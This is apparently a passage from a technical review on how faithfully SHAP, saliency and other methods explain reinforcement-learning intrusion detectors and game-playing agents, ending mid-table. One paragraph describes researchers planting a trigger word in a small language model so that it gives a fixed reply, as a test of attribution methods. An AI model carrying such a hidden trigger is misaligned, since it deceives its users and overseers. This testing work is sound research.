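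Larriva-Novo and colleagues trained the model with PPO in episodes of a single record. They reasoned that the records had no order in time and that a label had no effect on the next record, so in longer episodes the algorithm would have been learning from transitions that were only noise. The model did best with 28 features and with training data balanced by SMOTE, which adds synthetic records of rare classes by interpolating between similar real ones. The researchers do not state the rewards.

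The trained policy outputs a probability for each of the nine labels, and KernelSHAP attributed these probabilities to the features. The background data were 100 artificial records, each summarising a cluster of similar records. Larriva-Novo and colleagues explained 5,000 random test records, which takes over a billion model evaluations at the SHAP library's default sample size.

The SHAP results are presented at three levels. For a single record labelled "reconnaissance", a chart shows the ten features with the largest SHAP values. For each class, a plot shows how the values of the top features relate to their SHAP values over all 5,000 records. For value ranges, the software divides a numerical feature into four equal intervals and averages the SHAP values in each. Intervals with a positive average are treated as signs of the class, and the table shows these signs for an "analysis" attack.

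| Feature | Sign of an "analysis" attack |
|---|---|
| Protocol | UDP or TCP |
| Service | None or HTTP, but not DNS |
| Time to live of packets from the source | Below 63.75 |
| Mean size of packets from the destination | Below 362.75 |
| Recent connections with the same service and destination | 16.25 or more |
| Recent connections with the same service and source | 16.5 or more |
| Recent connections with the same source and destination | At least 17 but below 49 |

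Larriva-Novo and colleagues suggest that administrators could turn such ranges into filter rules for their security tools.

### What the thresholds measure

The numbers in the table are the edges of the four intervals, not boundaries that the model learned. The time to live is a counter with a maximum of 255, so the first of four equal intervals ends at 63.75. With five intervals, the first would end at 51, although the model would be the same. Larriva-Novo and colleagues acknowledge that the precision of the ranges depends on the number of intervals.

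A filter based on these ranges could also block a lot of harmless traffic. Linux computers usually send packets with a time to live of 64, and each router subtracts one, so these packets fall below 63.75 after a single router. The model cannot prevent this error, because its training data contained no harmless connections. A positive SHAP value for "analysis" means that a feature made this label more probable compared with the other eight kinds of attack, not with normal use.

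In the class-level plots, the low time to live also counts towards "exploits", so it is not specific to "analysis". Like other averages over value ranges, these plots can also hide interactions between features.

### What an explanation of a weaker model is worth

The RL model had the lowest accuracy of the five model types that Larriva-Novo and colleagues compared. The table shows four of them, each with its best training data. Precision is the share of records assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of records in a class that the model finds. F1 combines the two. All three are averages that weight the nine classes equally.

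| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Supervised neural network | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| RL model | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The fifth model, a single decision tree, had an accuracy of 0.80. Its reported F1 is also 0.80, which must be a misprint, because an average F1 can't exceed the mean of the average precision and recall, which is 0.63 here.

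Larriva-Novo and colleagues conclude that RL was not optimal for this task and recommend XGBoost. However, RL may account for little of the gap between the RL model and XGBoost. The supervised neural network scored only 0.02 higher than the RL model in accuracy and F1, so most of XGBoost's advantage probably comes from using trees on tabular data.

The RL model found as large a share of each class, on average, as XGBoost did, but its labels were much less reliable. Its average precision was 0.48, so a faithful explanation of a label would often explain a mistake. A developer could use the explanation to find out what went wrong, but an analyst could easily take it as evidence that the label is right.

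An operator who follows the recommendation and installs XGBoost can't use the RL model's explanations, since the two models may rely on different features. XGBoost can also be explained with the fast, exact SHAP algorithm for trees.

Explaining a less accurate model makes more sense when there is a good reason to use it. In *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation*, Anwer, Faroog and colleagues (2026) trained a small DQN to detect attacks on connected vehicles. It separated attacks from harmless traffic on UNSW-NB15 with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for an ensemble of tree models. But the DQN took only 46 microseconds per connection, while the ensemble took 2,205, which is more than the one millisecond that Anwer and colleagues allow for braking and steering. If the DQN is the only model fast enough to install,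 then its decisions are the ones that need explaining.

An operator can test filter rules derived from SHAP values without knowing whether the explanations are faithful. The operator only needs to run a rule on labelled traffic, including harmless connections, and count the attacks it catches and the false alarms it raises. Larriva-Novo and colleagues report no such test. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a suitable comparison for supervised detectors. One condition has no explanations, another produces explanations but changes nothing, and a third uses them to adjust alarm thresholds according to fixed rules. Any fall in false alarms in the third condition is then credited to the adjustments rather than to the explanations themselves.

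### Oversampling before the split

SMOTE should run only on training data. If it runs before the data are split, a synthetic test record can lie between two training records, which makes the test too easy. Anwer and colleagues give this as one reason to distrust a reported accuracy of 100% on UNSW-NB15.

Larriva-Novo and colleagues describe the balancing first and the split into 75% training and 25% test data second, which suggests that they made this mistake. Their results show that the test set was not balanced. If every class had the same number of test records, accuracy would equal average recall, but the RL model had an accuracy of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.60. There may still have been a subtler leak, if SMOTE built some of the training records from real test records.

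A model trained on balanced data learns to treat all nine attacks as about equally common, so it assigns rare labels too often on real traffic. This partly explains why it labels some traffic "analysis", but SHAP doesn't attribute this effect to any feature.

### Connections with two protocols or none

The model receives the protocol as a one-hot encoding, which has one yes/no column for each protocol, and exactly one column should be on. KernelSHAP treats each column as a separate feature, so it can keep one column from the record being explained and fill in another from the background data. Suppose the explained record uses UDP and the background record uses TCP. The table shows what the model receives, depending on which of the two columns KernelSHAP keeps from the explained record.

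| Columns kept | UDP column | TCP column | Resulting protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | UDP |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | TCP |
| Only UDP | 1 | 1 | Two at once |
| Only TCP | 0 | 0 | None |

Two of the four combinations are impossible. Background records made by clustering can add to the problem, because a cluster centre is an average. If 60% of the connections in a cluster use UDP and 40% use TCP, the centre has 0.6 in the UDP column and 0.4 in the TCP column unless the software rounds them.

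Larriva-Novo and colleagues add up the SHAP values of the separate protocol columns in some of their charts to give the protocol a single score. This makes the charts easier to read, but the total still depends on the model's outputs for impossible connections. It would be better to switch all protocol columns together and use real records as the background. Some impossible mixtures would remain, because the 28 features include TCP handshake time, and UDP connections have no handshake.

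The problem affects their most prominent result. Protocol and other categorical features dominate the global explanation, and Larriva-Novo and colleagues infer that the protocol seems to be enough to detect DoS, backdoor, fuzzer and shellcode attacks. Training a classifier on the protocol alone would have tested this directly, but they do not report doing so. They also report no other test of faithfulness, such as changing a highly ranked feature to see whether the label changes.

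### Can KernelSHAP explain a Q-learning model?

Larriva-Novo and colleagues chose PPO partly because they believed KernelSHAP could not explain a DQN. They write that KernelSHAP requires a function that outputs a probability distribution, whereas a DQN has a deterministic policy.

This is true only in the narrow sense that the standard prediction function of Stable-Baselines3, the RL library they used, returns just the number of the chosen label. Averaging such numbers is meaningless, as Beechey and colleagues pointed out for discrete actions in general. But a DQN computes a Q-value for every label before selecting one, and KernelSHAP can attribute those values. SHAP's documentation describes KernelSHAP as a method for explaining "the output of any function", and the function may return one number or several.

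PPO's network always gives the same probabilities for the same record, so the output is random only if the software draws a label from them. SHAP needs probabilities only for an optional setting that converts the output to log-odds. That conversion fails for Q-values outside the range 0 to 1, such as −0.4 or 1.3, but the default setting leaves the output unchanged.

A later paper, *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection*, does include SHAP plots for a dueling Q-network, though without stating which output they explain.

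The vehicle detector of Anwer and colleagues shows why the difference between two Q-values is often a better output to explain than a single Q-value. In their tests on CICIDS2017, another public dataset, the reward was +1 for a correct label, −5 for a missed attack and −1 for a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, the expected immediate rewards are

$$r(\text{attack}) = 2p - 1, \qquad r(\text{harmless}) = 1 - 6p$$

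and their difference is $8p - 2$. For a connection that is certainly harmless, the two labels are therefore only 2 points apart. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a Q-value can also include up to 99 points of rewards from later, unrelated connections. An error of about 2% in the network's estimate of them is as large as the whole difference between the labels.

Anwer and colleagues also add a bonus to the training target for each record, equal to 0.1 times the similarity between the network's internal representations of that record and the next. A feature can therefore raise the Q-value of "attack" because it makes the connection resemble other connections, even if it is unrelated to whether there is an attack. The bonus is the same for both labels, so if the Q-values are learned well, subtracting one from the other cancels it, along with the rewards from later connections.

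### Systems in which RL has another job

In *Graph Convolution Neural Network and Deep Q-Network Optimization-Based Intrusion Detection*, Mwiga, Dida and colleagues (2026) use RL to help build a separate classifier. They link similar connections in a graph and use attention weights to set how much each connection's neighbours influence its classification. They train the classifier on labelled data with cross-entropy. When its loss is too high, a DQN raises the attention weights by 0.05, lowers them by 0.05, resets them or leaves them unchanged, and its reward is the resulting fall in the loss. The SHAP and LIME plots explain the labels the classifier assigns, not the DQN's adjustments.

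Adding the DQN raised accuracy on UNSW-NB15 from 92% to 97%, but the test data may have contained synthetic records. Mwiga and colleagues write that they split the data first and resampled only the training data. But their resampled classes of 107,604 harmless and 101,746 malicious connections add up to 209,350, exactly the number they then divide into training and test data.

*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), which concerns networks of medical devices, uses RL and explanations in less directly connected ways. PPO controls honeypots, which are decoys that attract attackers, while SHAP, LIME and two other methods explain a separate detector.

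By contrast, *Transformer–DDQN-Based Explainable and Active Intrusion Detection Architecture for Network Traffic Analysis* (Okutan Kara and Boyacı, 2026) uses RL to train the decision-maker itself. The system chooses whether to ignore, log, escalate or block a connection, rather than assigning it a class. Its reward balances accurate detection against operational cost, so an explanation of why it blocked a connection should cover the cost of blocking as well as the signs of an attack. The paper analyses the decisions with Integrated Gradients. It reports F1 scores above 99% on two datasets, but these measure detection and are no evidence that the attributions are faithful.

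In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) explain simulated attackers trained with RL to break into computer networks. One layer of their framework compares the agent's behaviour before and after it has taken over half of the network. The other tracks how its Q-values change during training and which experiences produce the largest gaps between predicted and observed value. Late in training, the action with the highest average Q-value was cracking a password store in simulated networks of 22 and 100 computers, and remotely probing Windows computers in a network of 500.

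Goel and colleagues suggest that scouting is worth more in a large network, and that two spikes in surprise during training may mark the discovery of new ways to move between computers. They tested neither idea separately and call their experiments illustrative case studies. For a one-step classifier, the same measure of surprise would pick out records whose reward differed most from the predicted reward. That could help a developer find mislabelled or ambiguous records, but it wouldn't show which features led to a label.

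### Plausible stories and real shortcuts

Several of these papers interpret SHAP plots by comparing them with expert knowledge of attacks. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* reports an accuracy of 99.68% on CIC-IDS2018, a dataset in which 89% of the connections are harmless. The paper links the most important features to activities including scanning, buffer overflows and data theft. These links may be correct as general facts about network security, but none of these activities is a label in the dataset, so the detector can't have learned to recognise them as categories. The number of connections in the reported results also equals the size of the whole dataset, so there is no sign of a separate test set.

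Mwiga and colleagues interpret their plots in the same way. On UNSW-NB15, the second most important feature was the first sequence number that the destination sends in a TCP connection, which they say helps to reveal abnormal connection attempts. But modern operating systems choose this number almost at random, so its exact value should be of little use in detecting an attack. The SHAP score would also fit a network that had only learned whether the field is empty, which would show whether the connection uses TCP, or one that had picked up a quirk of the dataset.

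On CICIDS2017, their most important feature was the destination port, which indicates the service a connection is meant for. Mwiga and colleagues see this as a sign that the model captures how attacks use particular ports. However, the creators of such datasets often aim each scripted attack at a fixed port, and the port alone can separate attacks from harmless traffic with at least 70% accuracy on balanced data. The SHAP score may well be faithful here, but if so, the detector relies on the port and could fail when attackers choose another one.

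Finding such problems is probably the best use of a case report, since a single suspicious feature is enough to justify a closer look. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues present a systematic method for finding them in classifiers of encrypted traffic. They compare how a model behaves on its training data and on a second dataset that has the same features but comes from a different setting. Together with feature explanations, this comparison helps identify features that are useful only in the training data.

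A SHAP plot that looks sensible is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can look sensible too. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tests SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients more strictly, though on a detector trained without RL.

Researchers can also test the detector itself. Anwer and colleagues did this with data from a car's internal network, on which their DQN reached 99.99% accuracy. When they left one type of attack out of the training data and tested the models on it, every model did little better than chance. They concluded that the models had mostly memorised the identifiers of known attack messages.

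## Experiments that test explanations by changing or hiding inputs

An explanation of one decision implies predictions about other inputs. If a detector raised an alarm because of the destination port, then changing the port should change its output, but changing a field it doesn't use should not. Researchers have tested these predictions by changing inputs, hiding them, and training models to rely on a known feature. Most of these experiments used game-playing agents, because a simulator can show exactly what follows from a change. None of the experiments below used a one-step RL classifier.

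### Claims based on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how others had used saliency maps of RL agents. Of 90 papers, 11 cited such maps as evidence, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent repeated its old moves and left the pellet uneaten.

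No experiment could have settled some of the other claims. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating separately which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. An analyst could do the same for an intrusion detector to get a testable prediction. If the number of ports contacted has a high score because the detector has learned to recognise port scans, the detector should also flag scans of ports that never appeared in its training data.

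### Changing the game instead of its pixels

Perturbation methods alter pixels, which can produce frames the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's internal state, such as the positions of objects, and let the game draw the new frame. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that gives researchers access to this state.

A change to the game state can be a poor test if it alters too much. For instance, moving the player to another part of the board also changes its distance from everything else. A better test keeps the concept being tested intact. Moving a whole brick wall sideways preserves any tunnel through it, so an agent that has learned about tunnels in general should also respond to the tunnel in its new place.

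The first of their three experiments, all on agents trained with A2C, used the game Breakout. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which has led people to conclude that agents learn to aim at it. When the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, saliency on the tunnel became weaker, and when they shifted them to the right, it became stronger. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the saliency had depended on where the tunnel was.

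This counts against the claim that the network aims at tunnels, but not necessarily against the map. If the network responds to a gap only in certain places, a faithful map should change when the gap moves. The mistake was to interpret a response specific to one location as evidence of a general concept.

The second experiment used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded how much the agent's reward and the score's saliency each differed from normal play. The table shows the correlation between these two differences.

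| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blurring | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The changes harmed the agent to different degrees, often by getting it killed early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. Even a correlation of 0.286 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper describes the object-saliency correlations as insignificant for all but one change, but its table lists three of the four as significant. Those significance tests are unreliable because they appear to treat 1,000 successive moments of play as independent, and because saliency was counted as zero after an agent died, which could produce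 some correlation by itself.

Altering the score lowered the agent's reward, so the agent did depend on the score, as the saliency maps suggested. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score, and so did not show which alterations would lower the reward most. Attributions for a detector have the same limit. A high attribution for packet size may correctly show that the detector uses packet size without showing how a particular new value would affect its output.

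The third experiment tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. With object saliency, 1,000 frames of normal play showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency across the five enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. With saliency measured by blurring, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in normal play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant relationship, and it was weak (−0.13). Something else that varied with distance during normal play may have produced most of the pattern.

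Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps an exploratory tool. Researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis about an agent, but they need a separate experiment to confirm it. Many of the claims Atrey and colleagues criticise concern strategies that unfold over many moves, which a one-step classifier does not have. But their objection still applies fully when someone takes a high score for a single field to mean that the classifier recognises a concept such as "port scanning".

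### When saliency predicted what would break

Later experiments used saliency for a simpler task and got better results. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the saliency of all pixels in an object, averages the total over a fixed set of frames, then tests whether the agent depends on that object. Its main method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

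The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. At the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

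The control makes this fairly strong evidence because it rules out the possibility that DQN agents fail whenever something looks unfamiliar. The other three saliency methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring) also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. The result is relevant to RL classifiers because it suggests that DQN and PPO can lead networks of the same design to rely on different inputs. The researchers partly attribute the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which DQN keeps learning, and DQN classifiers use one too.

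In a second experiment, A2C agents played a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned rewards only from the first ball, while others also earned them for bouncing the second ball back. The researchers gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even after the balls had swapped colours. Agents that had never earned rewards from the second ball still sometimes went for it, and their saliency profiles had shown some reliance on it.

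The third experiment is harder to interpret. PPO agents controlled a simulated arm that had to press coloured buttons. When the buttons always stayed in the same place, the agents relied little on seeing them, apparently because sensing the arm's position was enough. When the buttons moved during training, the buttons' saliency rose. But the agents trained with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so the two groups also differed in whether they had mastered their task.

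These results are consistent with those of Atrey and colleagues. Saliency indicated reasonably well whether an agent depended on an object, but it was a poor guide to what the agent had learned about that object.

### Hiding inputs from a model that is used to missing them

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another common test, which removes the features that an explanation marks as critical and measures how much the agent's performance drops. However, a network trained only on complete inputs may respond arbitrarily to incomplete ones, which are off-manifold (unlike the data it was trained on).

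Some methods explain an image classifier's label, such as "bird", by searching for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the label when random noise replaces the rest. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) describes one photograph for which the chosen pixels formed the outline of a new bird's head. The method would score very well on a hiding test, but its explanation would point to something that was not in the original photograph.

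They address this by making missing information a normal part of training. They trained PPO agents to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a seven-column grid and try to get four in a row. During training, they hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces. The agent could still see which squares were occupied, so it could always make a legal move. One agent trained with up to half of the colours hidden, and another with up to all of them.

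Agents trained with hidden colours played worse. Against a program that simulates 1,000 games before each move, an agent trained with full information won 94% of its games, one trained with up to half of the colours hidden won 66%, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 47%. Wäldchen and colleagues used the second agent for their main comparison. The probability it gives a move when it sees only some of the colours serves directly as the characteristic function, so the hidden colours do not have to be filled in with background data.

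For their first test, they collected 500 final positions in which the agent's confidence in a winning move was at least 90%. Such a move completes a line with three pieces already on the board. They counted how many of those pieces ranked in the top three of each explanation. They estimated Shapley values from about 26,500 random orderings of the pieces. When they used only orderings that left at least half of the colours visible, the top three by Shapley value included two or more of the pieces in at least 75% of positions. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network, did much better, as did plain gradients, LRP and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values in a single backward pass.

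The second test was a tournament between attribution methods, with 1,000 games for each pair. Before each move, a method explained the move that the agent would make with full information. The agent then saw only the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces and chose its actual move. The same network played both sides, so the only difference was which colours each method revealed. DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation and a search method based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm did best, with roughly equal results. Gradients, LRP and the related Deep Taylor method were weaker, and SmoothGrad was the weakest. Sampled Shapley values were not included in the tournament.

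The search method's results show that the two tests measure different things. The method looks for a small set of pieces that keeps the agent's probability for its chosen move as close as possible to the original, which is nearly what the tournament rewards. But it was worse than sampled Shapley values at finding the decisive pieces, and it often chose pieces that led the agent to the right move for a different reason. An explanation can therefore score well on a hiding test by steering the model to the same decision, even if it does not identify what originally produced that decision.

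The test on final positions assumes that the agent chooses the winning move because of the three pieces in the line. This is plausible, but the network could have learned to use another pattern that usually accompanies a win.

### Why the Shapley values did poorly

Surprisingly, Shapley values did worse than quick approximations, despite having the best theoretical foundation. Wäldchen and colleagues explain that with more than half of the colours hidden, the policy was close to random in many positions, even for the agent trained with all levels of hiding. Shapley values average over such cases, which adds noise. This fits their finding that excluding boards with more than half of the colours hidden improved the Shapley values.

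The same problem would affect a one-step classifier trained with PPO on partly hidden records. Suppose that the visible features imply an attack with probability $p$, and that the policy answers "attack" with probability $\pi$. With rewards of +1 and −1, its expected reward is

$$(2\pi - 1)(2p - 1).$$

If $p$ is 0.5, every policy's average reward is zero, so the reward doesn't push the network toward any particular output. If $p$ is 0.51, switching from always answering "harmless" to always answering "attack" raises the average reward by only 0.04. The network's output on nearly empty records can therefore be almost anything.

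Wäldchen and colleagues suggest Q-learning as a remedy, because an estimate of future reward is still well defined when little of the input is visible. For the one-step classifier, the correct Q-value of "attack" is $2p - 1$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.02 when $p$ is 0.51. A DQN trained on partly hidden records has a definite target for each record, so it should be the better choice for this kind of explanation. They also suggest an extra "I don't know" answer that gets a higher reward than a wrong label, which would be easy to add to a classifier's actions and rewards.

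### Detecting reliance on a misleading feature

Hiding and changing inputs can also reveal that a model relies on a feature it should ignore. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, developed a method for detecting this in models that use tables of features, a setting closer to most RL classifiers than the Atari experiments are. In their motivating example, a medical system learns to send patients with arm pain to urgent care because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack. It then also sends a patient with a minor arm injury to urgent care.

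ReCCoVER first selects states where the agent's expected reward is at a local maximum, usually just before the agent completes part of its task. It then changes one feature at a time in each state and keeps only the altered states that the agent had met at most once in recorded play. Finally, it runs the agent for a few steps from each altered state it kept.

An agent may do badly in an altered state only because the change made the task impossible. To check for this, ReCCoVER trains a second network on random subsets of the features, so it learns a separate policy for each subset. If one of these policies does much better than the agent in the altered state, the task was still possible, and the agent probably failed because it relied on a feature that the other policy ignored.

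Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on agents they had deliberately misled. In a taxi game, they added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination and scrambled the destination during training, so the agent learned to rely on the description. ReCCoVER examined 16 states and flagged 4, all drop-offs, one for each possible destination. The rest were pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In a traffic game, the misled agent copied the car in front and ignored the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two states, the one where the light was red but the car ahead drove on. After the agents were retrained with better features in the flagged situations, it flagged nothing in either game.

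The method found the faults its designers had planted, but with a lot of human help. The researchers hand-picked the subsets of features it considered, using only 4 of the 32 possible subsets in the taxi game and 3 of the 64 in the traffic game. They also inspected the flagged states themselves to work out where the agent went wrong. The experiments didn't test whether SHAP or any other attribution method would have exposed the same faults, although the misled agents would be well suited to such a test.

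### Planting a feature with a known role

The deliberate misleading in ReCCoVER is an example of a planted-feature test, in which a researcher makes a model depend on a known feature and checks whether an explanation reveals it. Greydanus and colleagues tested their blurring method this way by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames. The pixels encoded the move that a strong expert agent would make. They trained one group of agents with these hints and a control group with random ones. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, because they highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that had learned to use them.

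The game-playing agents learned by supervised imitation of the expert rather than from rewards, so in that respect the experiment resembles ordinary classification more than RL. The test was also easy because a single cue in a fixed place revealed the whole answer. The researchers judged the maps by eye.

A stricter approach is to build the whole network by hand, so that the effect of every feature is known. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this in *XAI-Units* for small tabular models with ten or twenty features. The table shows the mean squared error of several methods, where zero is perfect.

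| Rule built into the network | KernelSHAP | Sampled Shapley values | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Some features cancel others | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 | 0.175 |
| One feature sets the weight of another | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| True only if all features are true | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.000 |

All four methods are exact on the weighted sum, and KernelSHAP has the largest error on everything else. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the linear model it fits. That can't be the whole explanation, because the linear model gives exact Shapley values when fitted to all groups of features. KernelSHAP and the sampling method estimate the same values, so the gap between 0.355 and 0.010 in the last row probably comes from too few samples or from other settings. An analyst could make the same mistake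 with a real detector and not be able to tell from the output.

The scores also depend on which attributions are treated as correct. Lee and colleagues derived the correct attributions by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, so a method that measures something else can score lower without being wrong.

One of their models contains features that raise the scores of all classes equally, without affecting the label. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input, should assign these features no importance, but a popular software library assigned them a great deal. This was due to an error in the library, and correcting it reduced the error score from 62.9 to zero. A similar model would be a good check for explanations of DQN classifiers, because a feature can raise all Q-values together without affecting the choice of label.

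They also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Removing one word at a time identified the trigger perfectly, with a score of 1.00, while sampled Shapley values scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. On a version that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method scored above 0.08. Researchers who plant a feature to test explanations therefore also need to confirm that the model uses it consistently.

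Real data have no such known correct answers, so *AGOP-IxG* (2026), another benchmark for tabular data, uses synthetic tasks. It warns that results may differ on more complex real data or with other kinds of model. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) try to combine complexity with a known answer. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a program through which gradients can be computed, and it reproduces all 64 supported games pixel for pixel. Researchers can look up exactly which byte of memory or joystick movement produced a given pixel and compare this with an attribution. So far they have shown only that such tests are feasible. The tests would also concern the console's fixed program, not a trained policy, and the gradients come from a smoothed version of the console's logic because the original logic has no gradients.

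### A decoy that the model cannot have learned

The reverse of planting a feature is to add one that the model has no reason to use. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained models on data in which one column was pure noise, then made that column follow the model's output at test time only. The model could not have learned this relationship, so a faithful explanation should give the column little or no credit. They report that SHAP and LIME are prone to crediting such decoys in tables, images and text.

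An explanation that credits a decoy column may be partly right, because a trained network may well have kept some small weights on that column. If the network truly ignores the column, its exact marginal Shapley value is zero, so any credit in a marginal estimate must come from sampling error. Conditional Shapley values would credit the decoy even if the network ignored it. Changing only the decoy and watching the output would show whether the network uses it, which needs to be checked before blaming the explanation.

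### Running the tests on a tabular RL classifier

These tests are easy to adapt to a one-step intrusion detector. To plant a feature, one adds a yes/no column, here called the marker, and switches it on at random in 10% of training records. The training code computes the reward, so it can give +1 for "attack" and −1 for "harmless" whenever the marker is on, and the normal reward otherwise. A control detector trains on the same table with normal rewards throughout, so the marker has no effect on its rewards.

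The next step is to confirm that the first detector has learned the rule. Switching the marker on in test records should change nearly every "harmless" label to "attack" for this detector and have no effect on the control. Explanations are worth computing only after this check succeeds. They should give the marker a high score for the first detector and a score near zero for the control. Repeating the training several times shows how much the scores vary between runs.

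The choice of test records matters. Suppose the detector labels 30% of records "attack" when the marker is off. Counting "attack" as 1, its average output is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$. If we treat all the other features as a single player, the exact Shapley values for a record with the marker on are as follows.

| What the other features would lead to | Marker | All other features |
|---|---|---|
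| "Harmless" | 0.765 | −0.135 |
| "Attack" | 0.315 | 0.315 |

In the second row, the other features get half of the credit because they would have caused the alarm even without the marker. An explanation that ranks the marker below another feature on such a record isn't necessarily wrong. The clearest test uses records that the detector labels "harmless" without the marker, and where adding the marker alone changes the label.

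A single decisive marker is as easy to find as the hint pixels, so a method that finds it should also be tested on harder cases. One could plant two markers and reward "attack" only when exactly one is on, which would show whether a summary over many records loses the interaction. One could also plant two markers that nearly always match and scramble one in a small share of training records. The detector should then rely mainly on the other marker, and flipping each marker separately would confirm this.

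For explanations that involve the original features, changing the traffic instead of the table is the equivalent of changing the game state. Suppose a connection has 10 packets with a mean size of 100 bytes, for a total of 1,000 bytes. Changing only the packet count to 20 in the table creates a record that no connection could produce. Sending 20 packets of the same size and measuring the connection again also changes the total to 2,000. Editing the table shows which column the detector uses, while changing the traffic shows how it would respond to different traffic. Both tests are useful, but an explanation may pass one and fail the other.

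ReCCoVER's comparison also works without a game, but unrelated records have no local maxima to select, so one would test a sample of all records instead. The harder problem is knowing the right answer after a change. In the taxi simulator the destination is always known, but nobody can be certain whether a connection is still an attack after its duration has changed. Planted markers avoid this problem because the researcher wrote the rule and therefore knows the right answer.

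Finally, researchers can train the detector with random features hidden, as in Connect Four. Each feature needs a second column that records whether it is visible, since otherwise a hidden packet count would look the same to the network as a count of zero. The researchers then use each attribution method to choose half of the features to reveal, and count how often the detector still gives its original label. The results apply to the detector trained in this way, which may rely on different features from one trained on complete records. They are most useful if the team is willing to install the detector it tested.

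None of these experiments tests whether training by reward makes a classifier harder to explain, but the same planted data could be used to do so. A supervised network of the same design could learn the same rule from labels, with the records that contain the marker relabelled "attack". If both networks classify marked records as "attack" equally often, but an attribution method finds the marker less often in the network trained by reward, the difference would have to come from how the two networks learned.

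## Numerical scores of faithfulness

Tests with a planted feature require a model built for the purpose. For a classifier already in use, researchers more often calculate a score from only the model, the data and the explanation. These scores make explanation methods easy to rank, but each score uses a different definition of importance, and the ranking often depends on which score is used.

### Deletion and insertion

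*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) popularised the two most common scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes features from an input, most important first, and runs the model after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the model's output against the share of features removed. A small area is good, because the output should fall quickly if the explanation's ranking is right. Insertion starts from an empty input, such as a black image, and adds features in the same order, so a large area is good.

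Suppose the small detector has a third feature that it ignores. All three features are on, and removing one means switching it off. The table compares three rankings, first for the original detector and then for a version that raises an alarm when either of the first two features is on.

| Ranking, most important first | Needs both: deletion | Needs both: insertion | Needs either: deletion | Needs either: insertion |
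|---|---|---|---|---|
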